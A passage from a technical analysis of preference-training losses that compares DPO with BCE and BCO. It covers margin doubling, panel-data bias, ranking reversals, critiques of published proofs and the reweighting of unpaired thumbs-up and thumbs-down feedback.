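These measurements come from policies trained on the DPO loss, which depends only on the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy can satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the DPO loss just by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero. The results show that large drifts are possible, but the BCE loss penalises drift, so training on it may not produce drifts of the same size.

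### The gap as a penalty on midpoints

The BCE loss is the DPO loss plus the gap, so minimising it means minimising both together. The DPO loss stays the same when both rewards in a pair rise or fall by the same amount. The gap doesn't, and it acts as a penalty that pulls the midpoint towards delta. The strength of the pull is the derivative of the gap with respect to c:

pull = sinh(c) / (cosh(c) + cosh(m/2)) = sigmoid(a − delta) + sigmoid(b − delta) − 1,

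where sinh(c) = (exp(c) − exp(−c))/2. When the pull is positive, gradient descent lowers the midpoint, and when it is negative, gradient descent raises it. The right-hand side is the number of good answers the classifier expects in the pair, minus the one that the labels contain. If both rewards are far above delta, the classifier expects nearly two good answers, and the pull is close to its maximum of 1.

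The pull is weak for a pair with a wide margin as long as delta lies between the two rewards and far from both. When the midpoint is 2 above delta, the pull is 0.76 for a margin of 0 but only 0.12 for a margin of 8. As a function of the midpoint, the penalty has steep sides and a flat bottom that widens as the policy learns to separate the answers.

Each pair in Lin and Han's data consists of a wrong solution by Qwen3-8B and a copy that Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected with as few edits as possible, so the two answers often begin with the same text. The chosen answer's term in the loss raises the log-probability of that shared opening, and the rejected answer's term lowers it. These effects always cancel exactly in the DPO loss, but in the BCE loss they cancel only when the pull is zero. With a reward of 4 for the chosen answer, 3 for the rejected answer and no shift, the chosen term in the BCE loss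 pushes up with a weight of 0.018β and the rejected term pushes down with a weight of 0.953β, so the shared text becomes less likely overall. With delta at 3.5, both weights are 0.378β and the effects cancel.

Lin and Han describe the same situation as saturation, in which rewards rise together, the sigmoid flattens and the gradients vanish. This is true only of the chosen answer's term. The rejected answer's term keeps nearly its full gradient, so training on the pair continues, but almost entirely by suppressing the rejected answer. A higher delta restores the balance between the two terms.

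The choice of delta therefore determines which changes in the midpoints the penalty resists. With delta fixed at zero, the penalty pulls every midpoint towards zero, where the average of the pair's two log-probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. With delta at the fitted intercept, the pulls average out to zero across the data, by the condition given above. The penalty then narrows the spread of the midpoints but doesn't resist a drift that they all share, because delta moves with them. Setting delta to the mean midpoint, as BCO does, has approximately the same effect. This is consistent with Lin and Han's results, in which the version with a moving delta gave the chosen answers higher rewards and ended further from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence, than the version with delta at zero.

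The gap also depends on the margin. It shrinks as the rewards move apart in either direction, so for misranked pairs, minimising it would push the negative margin further below zero, against the DPO loss. At a margin of −2 with delta at the midpoint, the DPO loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.88 and the gap pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. The net push is upwards, as it is for every pair, but weaker than under the DPO loss alone.

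## Does minimising the bound also minimise the DPO loss?

Minimising the bound does not in general minimise the DPO loss, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any reward, the BCE loss and the DPO loss reach their minima at different rewards. With two answers, minimising the BCE loss makes the margin exactly twice as wide as minimising the DPO loss does. With more answers, it can widen some margins and narrow others, and in some data sets it reverses the order of the answers.

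### A margin twice as wide

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B many times and prefer A in a share p of the comparisons. Either answer can now be the chosen one, so let m stand for A's reward minus B's, whichever of them won. The average DPO loss is

p · log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(m)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is sigmoid(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when sigmoid(m) = p, or m = log[p / (1 − p)]. This is the log-odds of the preference, which equals the true reward difference if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

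In the BCE loss, A has the label 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses. A's part of the average loss is therefore the expression above with A's own reward in place of m, so it is lowest when A's reward is log[p / (1 − p)], the log-odds of A winning. B wins the remaining share, 1 − p, so its part is lowest when its reward is −log[p / (1 − p)]. The difference between these two rewards is 2 log[p / (1 − p)].

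If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, minimising the DPO loss gives a margin of 1.10, while minimising the BCE loss gives 2.20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2.20 implies that A wins 90% of the time. The DPO loss of the BCE solution is 0.655, compared with a minimum of 0.562. The excess arises because BCE counts A's win and B's loss as independent evidence, although they are the same event, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1.

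With delta at the midpoint, widening the margin from 1.10 to 2.20 raises the DPO loss by 0.092 but narrows the gap between the BCE and DPO losses by 0.154, so the BCE loss falls from 1.186 to 1.125.

The harm from the doubling depends on how strongly annotators agree. The last column of the table shows how far the DPO loss falls from its untrained value of 0.693 to its value at the BCE solution, as a share of the largest possible fall.

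| Share preferring A | DPO margin | BCE margin | Lowest DPO loss | DPO loss of BCE solution | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.673 | 0.692 | 5% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.562 | 0.655 | 29% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.325 | 0.452 | 66% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9.19 | 0.056 | 0.092 | 94% |

With two answers, the BCE solution always has a lower DPO loss than the untrained model, unless annotators are evenly split. When they are close to evenly split, it achieves almost none of the possible improvement. The bound is also too loose to prove most of these improvements, because it guarantees one only when the BCE loss is below 0.693, the untrained model's DPO loss. The lowest achievable BCE loss is twice the lowest DPO loss, so it is below 0.693 only when at least about 89% of annotators agree.

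Shifting the rewards by a nonzero delta doesn't help, because both of the best rewards move by the same amount and the margin between them stays doubled.

These results assume that the two rewards can take any values, which is an idealisation for a language model. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward of 1.10 requires the policy to make an answer 59,049 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. That is possible for a long answer, whose original probability is tiny, but not for a one-word answer that had a probability of 10%. The DPO loss is easier to reduce because it depends only on the difference between the rewards, and the policy can always widen that difference by making B less probable.

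### The same doubling in econometrics

Economists know this factor of two from panel data, which records the same people at several points in time. *Discrete Choices with Panel Data* (Arellano, 2003) works through an example with two periods and a yes-or-no outcome. Each person has their own intercept, which represents their tendency towards "yes", and the second period adds the same effect to everyone's log-odds. When this effect and all the intercepts are fitted together by maximum likelihood, the estimated effect approaches twice its true value as the number of people grows.

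People with the same outcome in both periods don't affect the estimate, because an extreme enough intercept fits them perfectly whatever the effect is. For a person whose outcome changes, the best intercept gives log-odds of minus half the effect in the first period and plus half the effect in the second. Maximum likelihood then sets sigmoid(estimated effect / 2) equal to the share of these people who went from "no" to "yes". The true share is sigmoid(true effect), so the estimate is double the true effect.

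A preference pair has the same structure if it has its own delta. The two answers correspond to the two periods, the labels to the outcomes, and minus delta to the intercept. The outcome changes in every pair, because one answer always has the label 1 and the other the label 0. The best delta for a pair is its midpoint, where the BCE loss becomes

2 log(1 + exp(−m/2)),

with m again the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's.

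This is twice the DPO loss at half the margin, or half the β. Training on the BCE loss with a separate midpoint for every pair and a β of 0.2 is therefore the same as training on the DPO loss with a β of 0.1, apart from a constant factor. This holds for any policy and any set of pairs. So even the tightest version of the bound has the wrong minimum if both losses use the same β, but doubling β in the BCE loss corrects this. Abrevaya (1997), in *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model*, proved the corresponding result for panel data with two periods, which is that the maximum likelihood estimate, after rescaling, equals the estimate from the conditional method described below.

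Collecting more data doesn't remove the doubling, because every new pair adds an intercept. Statisticians call these intercepts incidental parameters, which are of no interest in themselves and grow in number with the sample. Neyman and Scott showed in 1948 that such parameters can bias maximum likelihood estimates even with unlimited data. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives a rule of thumb that the bias is on the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one intercept for every two labels, that ratio stays near one half however many pairs there are.

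Conditional likelihood avoids the problem by removing the intercepts before fitting. It is the probability of a pair's observed labels, given that exactly one of them is 1. Delta cancels in this probability, so no parameter specific to each pair has to be estimated. The earlier proof by probability showed that the negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss, so the loss has the same form as the conditional likelihood that economists use for panel data.

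Arellano credits the method for the logistic model to Rasch (1960, 1961). According to *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020), Andersen showed in 1970 that its estimates converge to the true effect. The cancellation depends on the logistic curve. In a probit model, which uses the normal curve instead, conditioning on the sum of the labels doesn't remove the intercepts, and the size of the bias depends on how the intercepts vary between people.

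Conditional estimates may also fail to exist in a finite sample, because the likelihood can keep rising without reaching a maximum. The same can happen in preference training, where most pairs have only one label. A model flexible enough to fit every label can bring both losses towards zero by widening every margin without limit, so there are no finite minimisers to compare. The doubling matters when the model has to generalise across similar pairs on which annotators disagreed.

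### Three or more answers

BCO uses one delta for all pairs, and the doubling is no longer exact when a prompt has more than two answers. Minimising the BCE loss still sets each answer's reward to the log-odds of the share of comparisons it wins, plus delta, but that share now depends on several other answers.

Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and annotators compare every pair equally often, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The best answer beats the middle one 88.1% of the time and the worst one 98.2% of the time, so it wins 93.1% of its comparisons overall. Minimising the bound gives it a reward equal to the log-odds of that share, which is 2.61. The middle answer wins half its comparisons and gets 0, and by symmetry the worst gets −2.61. The order is right, but every margin is 30% too wide. The DPO loss of this solution is 0.288, close to the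 minimum of 0.274.

In another example, five answers have true scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and are again compared equally often. Their BCE scores are 3.32, 1.07, 0, −1.07 and −3.32. The true margin between neighbours is always 2, but the BCE margin is 2.25 between the top two answers and only 1.07 between the second and third. Changing β cannot correct both margins, because one is too wide and the other too narrow.

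The order is right in each of these examples, and it is always right when annotators compare every pair equally often. If answer i has a higher true reward than answer k, then i wins more often than k does against every other answer, and it wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. Its winning share is therefore higher. This argument assumes only that the chance of winning rises with the difference in true reward, which is a weaker assumption than the full Bradley-Terry model.

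### The argument that order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. They study separate models that score answers, not policies trained on an implicit reward. They call their requirement order consistency, meaning that an answer with a higher true reward than another also gets a higher learned score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies this, including one that doubles every margin.

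True rewards cannot be observed, so Sun and colleagues measure agreement with annotators instead. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true rewards are further apart. If a model agrees with the annotators on 95% of pairs and the annotators are right on 90%, the model must be right on at least 85%. It can be wrong only where it disagrees with the annotators or where the annotators are wrong, and those cases cover at most 5% + 10% = 15% of the pairs.

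Their Proposition 3.3 applies this argument to each size of reward difference. Suppose the model disagrees with annotators on at most a share d · e of all pairs, and we group the pairs by the difference between their true rewards. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, implies that the groups with a disagreement rate of at least e contain at most a share d of all pairs. In the remaining groups, the reasoning above shows that the model is right with probability at least ξ − e, where ξ is the annotators' accuracy at that reward difference.

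Sun and colleagues give a more complicated lower bound, (1 − e)ξ² + e(1 − ξ)². One step of their proof uses an upper bound where it needs a lower one. The proposition is still true, because their expression never exceeds the simpler bound, ξ − e, in the range they consider (e below 0.15 and ξ at least 0.5).

A more serious limitation is that the condition is hard to meet with noisy labels. It requires the model to agree with annotators on more than 85% of pairs, but no fixed ordering can agree with fresh labels more often than the annotators are right. In the default setting of the paper's experiments, the simulated annotators are wrong on 28% to 30% of pairs, so even a perfect reward model would fail the condition. A simpler argument covers this case. If annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, then with unlimited labels, the true ordering is the one that agrees with them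 most often.

### From pairs to a classifier

Sun and colleagues then replace agreement on pairs with the accuracy of a classifier that labels each answer separately. They justify this with a union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Their printed inequality is

P(both labels right) ≤ P(first label right) + P(second label right).

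This inequality is true but runs in the wrong direction for their purpose. Both sides measure correct predictions, so the aim is to make the left side large, and an upper bound doesn't guarantee that. If a classifier labels every answer good, the right side is 1 because exactly one answer in each pair is good, but the left side is 0 because the classifier never gets both labels right. The same inequality appears in the longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

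Replacing "right" with "wrong" repairs the argument:

P(at least one label wrong) ≤ P(first label wrong) + P(second label wrong).

If the classifier labels both answers correctly, it scores the preferred answer above its threshold and the other below it, so it also ranks them correctly. The sum of the two classification errors is therefore an upper bound on the ranking error. The BCE and DPO losses satisfy a similar inequality, with logarithmic losses in place of error counts. The original mistake seems to be one of notation, since the paper also defines its other losses as rates of agreement.

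The repaired bound can be loose because it penalises a classifier for answers of middling quality. In the three-answer example, the middle answer is good in half its comparisons and bad in the rest, so any fixed label for it is wrong half the time. The two classification errors sum to 42% on average, but the resulting order disagrees with annotators in only 8.5% of comparisons.

### What the Jensen argument proves

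A second link between classification and the Bradley-Terry model comes from Proposition D.1 in the paper by Sun and colleagues. It concerns the score that a classifier learns from unlimited data, which is the log-odds that an answer wins against its usual opponents. Write r_i for the true reward of answer i, and u_i = exp(r_i). Under the Bradley-Terry model, answer i beats opponent j with probability u_i / (u_i + u_j). As a function of u_j this curve is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average opponent:

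P(i wins) ≥ u_i / (u_i + average of u_j).

Converting both sides to log-odds gives

score of i ≥ r_i − C, where C = log(average of u_j).

This inequality has the correct direction, but it doesn't establish that the scores are in the right order. If A's score is at least 3 and B's is at least 2, A's could be 3 and B's could be 5. The longer version of the paper describes classifier scores as upper bounds on Bradley-Terry rewards, but this has limited meaning because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry reward doesn't change the model's predictions.

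Sun and colleagues also treat C as the same for every answer, which requires every answer to be compared with the same distribution of opponents. Even in the three-answer example, C varies because no answer is compared with itself. It is −0.57 for the best answer and 1.43 for the worst.

When the opponents come from the same distribution, the correct order follows without Jensen's inequality, because an answer with a higher reward is more likely to beat each possible opponent and so wins a larger share of its comparisons. Sun and colleagues propose comparing randomly chosen answers to different prompts, which would meet this condition. Comparing random answers to the same prompt from the same language model would also meet it when ordering answers within each prompt.

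### How the order can fail

The order can be wrong when answers are compared with different alternatives. Suppose four answers, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 3, 2.5, 0 and −3. Annotators compare A with B 45% of the time, C with D 45% of the time, and B with C 10% of the time. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the data is unlimited.

| Answer | True reward | Opponents | Winning share | BCE score |
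|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B only | 62% | 0.50 |
| B | 2.5 | A in 82% of comparisons, C in 18% | 48% | −0.09 |
| C | 0 | D in 82% of comparisons, B in 18% | 79% | 1.34 |
| D | −3 | C only | 5% | −3.00 |

Minimising the BCE loss ranks answer C first, above A and B. C wins the largest share of its comparisons because it is usually compared with D, a weaker answer, so its win rate overstates its strength relative to A and B. The constant in the Jensen argument also varies in this example, from 2.50 for answer A to 0.81 for answer C.

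Minimising the DPO loss recovers the true differences of 0.5, 2.5 and 3. The comparisons between B and C are only a tenth of the data, but they connect the strong answers to the weak ones. The BCE solution predicts that B beats C 19% of the time, when the true figure is 92%. Its DPO loss on those comparisons is 1.54, more than twice the untrained model's 0.693. Its average DPO loss over all comparisons is 0.551, which is above the minimum of 0.411 but still below the untrained model's, so the average does not show that B and C are ranked in the wrong order.

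More data wouldn't restore the order, and neither would a different value of the shared delta, which moves all four scores equally. Using a separate midpoint for every pair would restore it, with every margin doubled, and so would comparing all the pairs equally often.

A reversal needs at least three answers to a prompt. If there are only two, the BCE loss ranks first the one that annotators prefer more than half the time. Many preference data sets have only two answers per prompt, but a similar problem could still arise through generalisation. If answers in one style were mostly compared with weak alternatives, a model could learn to favour that style because it usually won, and then favour it on prompts where the alternatives are stronger.

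### When the scale matters

The order of the scores is enough when a system uses them only to choose the top answer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change which answer comes first. Sun and colleagues evaluate their reward models this way, with 500 answers per prompt. With true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, choosing by BCE score would return the right answer, but in the four-answer example it would return C, whose true reward is 3 below A's.

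The scale of the rewards matters when a policy trains against a KL penalty, because the policy then divides its probability between answers instead of always choosing the best one. The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and the policy moves further from the reference policy than the developer intended.

Suppose a reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each, β is 1, and the true rewards are 1.10 for A and 0 for B. This is the earlier case in which annotators prefer A 75% of the time. The best policy gives A a probability of 75%. The BCE loss doubles the margin, so its policy gives A a probability of 90%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.131 to 0.368. The true reward minus the KL penalty is 0.549 for the reference policy, 0.693 for the best policy and 0.621 for the BCE policy.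 The BCE policy ranks the two answers correctly but achieves only half the possible gain over the reference policy.

Scale matters for BCO too, because the scale of the implicit reward determines how the policy divides its probability between answers. The argument that rewards only need to rank answers correctly applies to a separate reward model used for selection, not to BCO. For isolated pairs of answers, doubling β would correct the scale, so comparing BCO with DPO at the same β may mean comparing different effective penalties. With more answers per prompt, a single adjustment to β may not correct the scale.

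Training runs may stop well before either minimum. Jung and colleagues trained with DPO, plain BCE and BCO at the same β, and plotted an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy. BCO ended at a similar value to DPO, and plain BCE ended lower. If the margins had doubled, we would expect both BCO and plain BCE to end higher than DPO, so the population minima are a poor guide to where these runs ended.

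## What must hold when the feedback does not come in pairs?

The bound applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only if the prompts have the same distribution for both kinds of feedback. This condition is enough to bound a DPO loss but not to recover the right rewards. Recovering them also requires the chance of a thumbs-up to depend on an answer's reward in a particular way, and even then a single delta may not suit every prompt.

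### Splitting the bound into two averages

The BCE loss splits into an average over chosen answers and an average over rejected answers, because expectation is linear (the average of a sum is the sum of the averages). Neither average depends on how the answers were paired, so a developer can compute one from a log of thumbs-up answers and the other from a log of thumbs-down answers. Their sum is an upper bound on the DPO loss, which the developer could not compute from those logs without knowing the pairs.

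Jung and colleagues require both averages to come from one distribution of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. The inequality holds whenever the thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs have the same distribution of prompts. We can then form imaginary pairs by drawing a prompt, a thumbs-up answer to it and a thumbs-down answer to it. The chosen answers in these pairs follow the thumbs-up distribution and the rejected answers follow the thumbs-down distribution, so the BCE loss exceeds the pairs' average DPO loss, even if no user ever saw two answers to one prompt.

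The imaginary pairs always contain one good answer and one bad one. Annotators who compare answers often see two good ones or two bad ones, and the bound doesn't cover those comparisons. It would hold for the DPO loss on an actual preference data set only if thumbs-up answers were distributed like chosen answers and thumbs-down answers like rejected ones, which is the stronger condition.

### When the prompts differ

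Jung and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Its thumbs-up answers come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down answers mostly from coding prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising the topic.

Suppose 80% of the thumbs-up answers concern writing and 20% coding, with the shares reversed for thumbs-down. A classifier that uses only the topic minimizes its BCE loss with logits of 1.39 for writing and −1.39 for coding. This lowers the loss from 1.386 before training to 1.001. But the classifier gives every answer to the same prompt the same reward, so all the margins are zero and the DPO loss is still 0.693. The BCE loss is still above the DPO loss here. If the shares were more lopsided than about 89% to 11%, it would drop below the DPO loss and the bound would fail.

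In the extreme case, every thumbs-up concerns writing and every thumbs-down concerns coding. A policy could leave the probabilities of the writing answers unchanged and make all the rated coding answers so improbable that their rewards fell to −10. With a delta of −5, the BCE loss would be 0.013. The policy would have learned to avoid its usual coding answers without learning which were better.

### Reweighting the prompts

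In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues dealt with this through a step they called underlying distribution matching. It starts with an embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers that represents its content. A separate classifier learns to predict from the embedding whether the prompt came from the thumbs-up or the thumbs-down data. If the two data sets are the same size, Bayes' rule turns its prediction into a density ratio, which measures how much more common a prompt is in one data set than in the other:

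w(x) = P(thumbs-up | x) / P(thumbs-down | x) = (frequency of x among thumbs-up prompts) / (frequency of x among thumbs-down prompts).

Training then multiplies each thumbs-down answer's term by w(x):

loss = average of log(1 + exp(−(r − delta))) over thumbs-up answers + average of w(x) · log(1 + exp(r − delta)) over thumbs-down answers.

The table applies this to the 80/20 example.

| | Writing | Coding |
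|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of thumbs-down prompts | 20% | 80% |
| Weight w(x) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Share of thumbs-down prompts after weighting | 80% | 20% |

After weighting, the topic no longer predicts the label, so a classifier that sees only the topic can't improve on 1.386. But weights this uneven make the thumbs-down average noisier, about as noisy as an unweighted average over 31% as many answers. No weight can correct for a topic that appears only among the thumbs-up prompts.

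The method assumes that the two data sets differ only in their prompts. If the thumbs-down answers came mostly from an older version of the model, the classifier inside the loss could learn to recognise that version's style, and weighting the prompts would not prevent this. The equal-size assumption is easier to relax. If there are nine times as many thumbs-up answers as thumbs-down ones, the predicted odds are nine times too high and can be divided by nine.

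The 2025 version drops distribution matching, which its experiments need only to a limited extent. Jung and colleagues tested graded ratings on HelpSteer2, a data set with two scored answers per prompt. They counted the top score as a thumbs-up and everything else as a thumbs-down, and excluded prompts whose two answers had equal scores. Two thumbs-up answers would have equal scores, so every thumbs-up answer left in the data has a thumbs-down partner. Of the 14,442 answers, 38.65% are thumbs-up, which implies about 5,580 prompts with one answer of each kind and 1,640 with two thumbs-down answers. About 37% of the thumbs-down answers thus belong to prompts with no thumbs-up answer. Logs from a real service could be much more lopsided, and the paper lists the lack of real binary feedback as its main limitation.

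Hugging Face still offers distribution matching in TRL, its library for preference training, as an option in a trainer labeled experimental. The documentation recommends it when the prompts in the two data sets "differ a lot". By default, TRL keeps the density ratio between 0.5 and 10. In the example above, the lower limit would raise the coding weight from 0.25 to 0.5, so coding would make up 33% of the weighted thumbs-down prompts instead of 20%. Raising a weight only increases the BCE loss, so the bound still holds. Lowering a weight to 10 could make the bound fail.

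### More of one label than the other

BCO averages the two data sets separately, which weights both labels equally, while a pooled average gives more weight to the more common label. In logistic regression, multiplying the weight of one class by k moves every ideal logit by log k. If 90% of the answers are thumbs-up, the pooled average raises every ideal logit by log 9, or 2.20, compared with equal weights. A fitted delta absorbs this shift and leaves the reward differences unchanged.

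BCO's delta can't correct for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers in advance, because it follows the rewards. If the thumbs-down answers have more influence, the loss lowers the rewards overall, delta follows them down, and this continues until the classifier separates the two kinds of answer well. This may be the instability that Jung and colleagues wanted to avoid when they oversampled the thumbs-up answers in HelpSteer2. Their appendix also gives a balancing weight of 1.58 for KTO, another method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but lists it under the symbol for thumbs-down answers, which were already the majority. Unless the symbol is a mistake, the weight made KTO's imbalance worse.

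A shortage of good answers appears to do more harm than a shortage of bad ones. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness after discarding 99% of either the good or the bad answers. They then measured its win rate against the preferred answers. With 1% of the bad answers left, the win rate was 48.33% for KTO and 48.87% for their own method, PRO. With 1% of the good answers left, it fell to 22.56% for KTO and 5.57% for PRO, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text.

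When the data contained few good answers, a stronger pull towards the reference policy raised PRO's result to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had achieved on the full data. So a lack of information in the labels can't fully explain the failure. A loss dominated by bad answers mostly pushes the policy away from those answers, and something else has to keep it near sensible text. Guo and colleagues didn't test BCO, which averages good and bad answers separately and so would at least have stopped the bad answers from dominating by number.

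### "Better" and "good" are different labels

In the previous section, the BCE loss doubled the margin when the labels came from comparisons of two answers, because it counted each comparison twice. When users instead rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the two ratings can be independent, and then the loss doesn't count the same feedback twice.

Suppose a user gives an answer a thumbs-up with probability

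P(thumbs-up) = sigmoid(R(x, y) − T),

where R is the answer's true reward and T is a threshold, the same for every answer. This is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for tests, with a pupil's ability in place of the reward and a question's difficulty in place of the threshold. If ratings are independent given the rewards, the negative log-likelihood of the data is the binary cross-entropy with R − T as the logit. With unlimited data, minimising it recovers every R − T exactly.

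DPO can recover the same reward differences if we pair a thumbs-up answer with a thumbs-down answer to the same prompt and treat the thumbs-up answer as chosen. By the earlier proof by probability, the threshold cancels, and the chance that answer 1 has the thumbs-up in such a pair is sigmoid(R₁ − R₂), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

For instance, suppose answer A has log-odds of approval of 1 and answer B has −0.5. Users then approve of A 73.1% of the time and of B 37.8% of the time. Among pairs with opposite labels, A is the approved answer in 81.8%. The log-odds of that share are 1.5, which is the difference between the two answers' log-odds. So with data of this kind, minimising the BCE loss also minimises the DPO loss, at the same β and without any doubling. This follows from how the labels arose, not from the upper bound.

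DPO has to discard pairs in which both answers have the same label, which are 44% of the pairs in this example. BCE uses every rating, but it relies on a common threshold. Suppose half the users have a threshold of −2 and half a threshold of 2, and two answers have rewards of 1 and −1. The average approval rates are then 61% and 39%, from which BCE infers a margin of 0.90 instead of 2. DPO still recovers the margin of 2 if each pair comes from a single user, because that user's threshold cancels. The thresholds don't cancel if a pair combines ratings from two users.

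### An offset for every prompt

Implicit rewards can't take arbitrary values, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1 for each prompt. If they could, a common threshold would be enough. Instead, a threshold of T on the true reward becomes T − β log Z(x) on the implicit reward, so the correct delta depends on the prompt. The β log Z(x) term cancels in the DPO loss, but BCE with a single delta can't adjust for it on each prompt.

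Suppose β is 1 and every answer is either good or bad. The log-odds of a thumbs-up are 2 for a good answer and −2 for a bad one. The reference policy gives good answers 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. The table shows the optimal policy for each prompt.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good answer, reference policy | 90% | 10% |
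| Probability of a good answer, optimal policy | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| Implicit reward of a good answer | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Implicit reward of a bad answer | −3.90 | −1.85 |
| Delta that the prompt needs | −1.90 | 0.15 |

The required offsets differ by 2.05. On the easy prompt, good answers already have 90% of the probability and can gain little more, so a good answer's implicit reward stays near zero however much users like it. On the hard prompt, good answers can gain much more probability, so their implicit reward can rise further. The same reward can therefore mean different things on different prompts.

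If both prompts are equally common and the rated answers come from the reference policy, the delta that minimises the BCE loss is about −1.79, close to the best value for the easy prompt. The margin on the easy prompt is then 3.9, near the true value of 4, but the margin on the hard prompt is 6.1. The policy gives a good answer to the hard prompt 98% of the time instead of 85.8%, which takes it further from the reference than it should be for the chosen β. DPO would recover a margin of 4 on both prompts.

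The size of the problem depends on β. At a β of 0.1, which Jung and colleagues used, the offsets in this example differ by only 0.22. The difference is small because β log Z(x) approaches the reward of the prompt's best answer as β shrinks, and the best answers to both prompts here are equally good. If the best answers to coding prompts had log-odds of 0 and those to writing prompts had log-odds of 2, the offsets would still differ by about 2.

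Distribution matching also changes these offsets, sometimes for the worse. It gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers equal total weight on each prompt, which subtracts the prompt's overall log-odds of a thumbs-up from every ideal logit. In the two-prompt example, those log-odds are 1.42 and −1.42. Matching narrows the difference between the required offsets from 2.05 to 0.78 when β is 1, but widens it from 0.22 to 2.61 when β is 0.1. Matching makes the bound valid in both cases, but it does not ensure that delta is well placed.

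### The same problem in noise-contrastive estimation

This contrast between pointwise and pairwise losses predates DPO. Noise-contrastive estimation trains a probability model to distinguish real data from artificial noise samples, which avoids computing the model's normaliser. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares two versions for models that predict a label from an input, such as the next word from the preceding ones. The binary objective trains the model to classify each label as real or noise, while the ranking objective trains it to pick the real label from a group that also contains noise.

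With one noise sample per real label, the ranking objective has the form of the DPO loss, and the binary objective has the form of the BCE loss with a shared shift. In both, a label's score minus its log-probability under the noise distribution takes the place of its reward. The proof that the BCE loss is larger than the DPO loss therefore also shows that the binary loss is larger than the ranking loss.

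Ma and Collins prove that the ranking objective recovers the true conditional probabilities even when the normaliser varies between inputs. The binary objective does so only if the normaliser is constant, or if the scores are flexible enough to absorb its variation. Their counterexample has two inputs and two labels, with normalisers of 4 and 6. For one input, the true probabilities of the labels are 25% and 75%, but the binary objective gives 30% and 70% even with unlimited data.

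In simulations with 16,000 examples, the binary objective with one shared shift reached a KL divergence from the truth of 0.19 with 100 possible inputs and 0.26 with 400. Giving each input its own shift restored consistency, but the error still grew with the number of inputs because each one added a parameter to estimate. The ranking objective's error didn't depend on the number of inputs. A separate delta for every prompt would also add a parameter per prompt, with almost no data to estimate it if each prompt had only one rating.

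The theory didn't settle which objective works better in practice. Ma and Collins also trained neural language models of three sizes on newspaper text and measured perplexity (lower is better). With 1,600 noise samples, the binary objective did better than the ranking objective at every size, scoring 104.8 against 110.6 for the small model and 75.9 against 77.5 for the large one. They suggest that the networks were flexible enough to keep their normalisers nearly constant. When they added a penalty to encourage this, the ranking objective did better for the medium and large models but not for the small one.

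Relying on the same flexibility to make BCO work would be risky, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1 however large the network is, while the scores in noise-contrastive estimation can take any level. In practice, the rated answers make up a tiny share of all possible text, so a policy can still raise or lower their rewards together by taking probability from unrated answers or giving it to them. A flexible policy could fit a single delta that way, but it would change the probability of text that nobody has judged.

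### Density ratios and a way round the bound

When thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers have equal weight, the ideal BCE logit is the logarithm of a density ratio. This ratio is the frequency with which a prompt and answer occur together in the thumbs-up data, divided by the same frequency in the thumbs-down data. Some recent methods estimate such ratios without starting from DPO.

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) treats the reference policy's answers to each prompt as a mixture of good and bad ones. The ratio between the reference policy and the distribution of good answers is then

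P(good | x) + P(bad | x) · (frequency of the answer among bad answers / frequency among good answers).

The method estimates the ratio on the right from unpaired data, without modelling how people compare answers, and trains the policy towards the distribution of good answers. This target differs from the one DPO and BCO inherit from RLHF, so even a perfect estimate would lead to a different model. In the two-prompt example, if "good" means a thumbs-up, the target policy would give the better kind of answer to the hard prompt 45% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the RLHF optimum at a β of 1. The formula also contains P(good | x), which varies by prompt and is hard to learn from one rating.

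When labels come from comparisons, a density ratio may not rank answers correctly. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a correct ranking, which is that a better answer has a higher ratio of wins to losses than a worse one. The four-answer example in the previous section violates this condition because answer C faced weaker opponents than answer A and so won a larger share of its comparisons.

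The DPO loss can also be adapted to single ratings without an upper bound. Guo and colleagues start from a decomposition that for one pair amounts to

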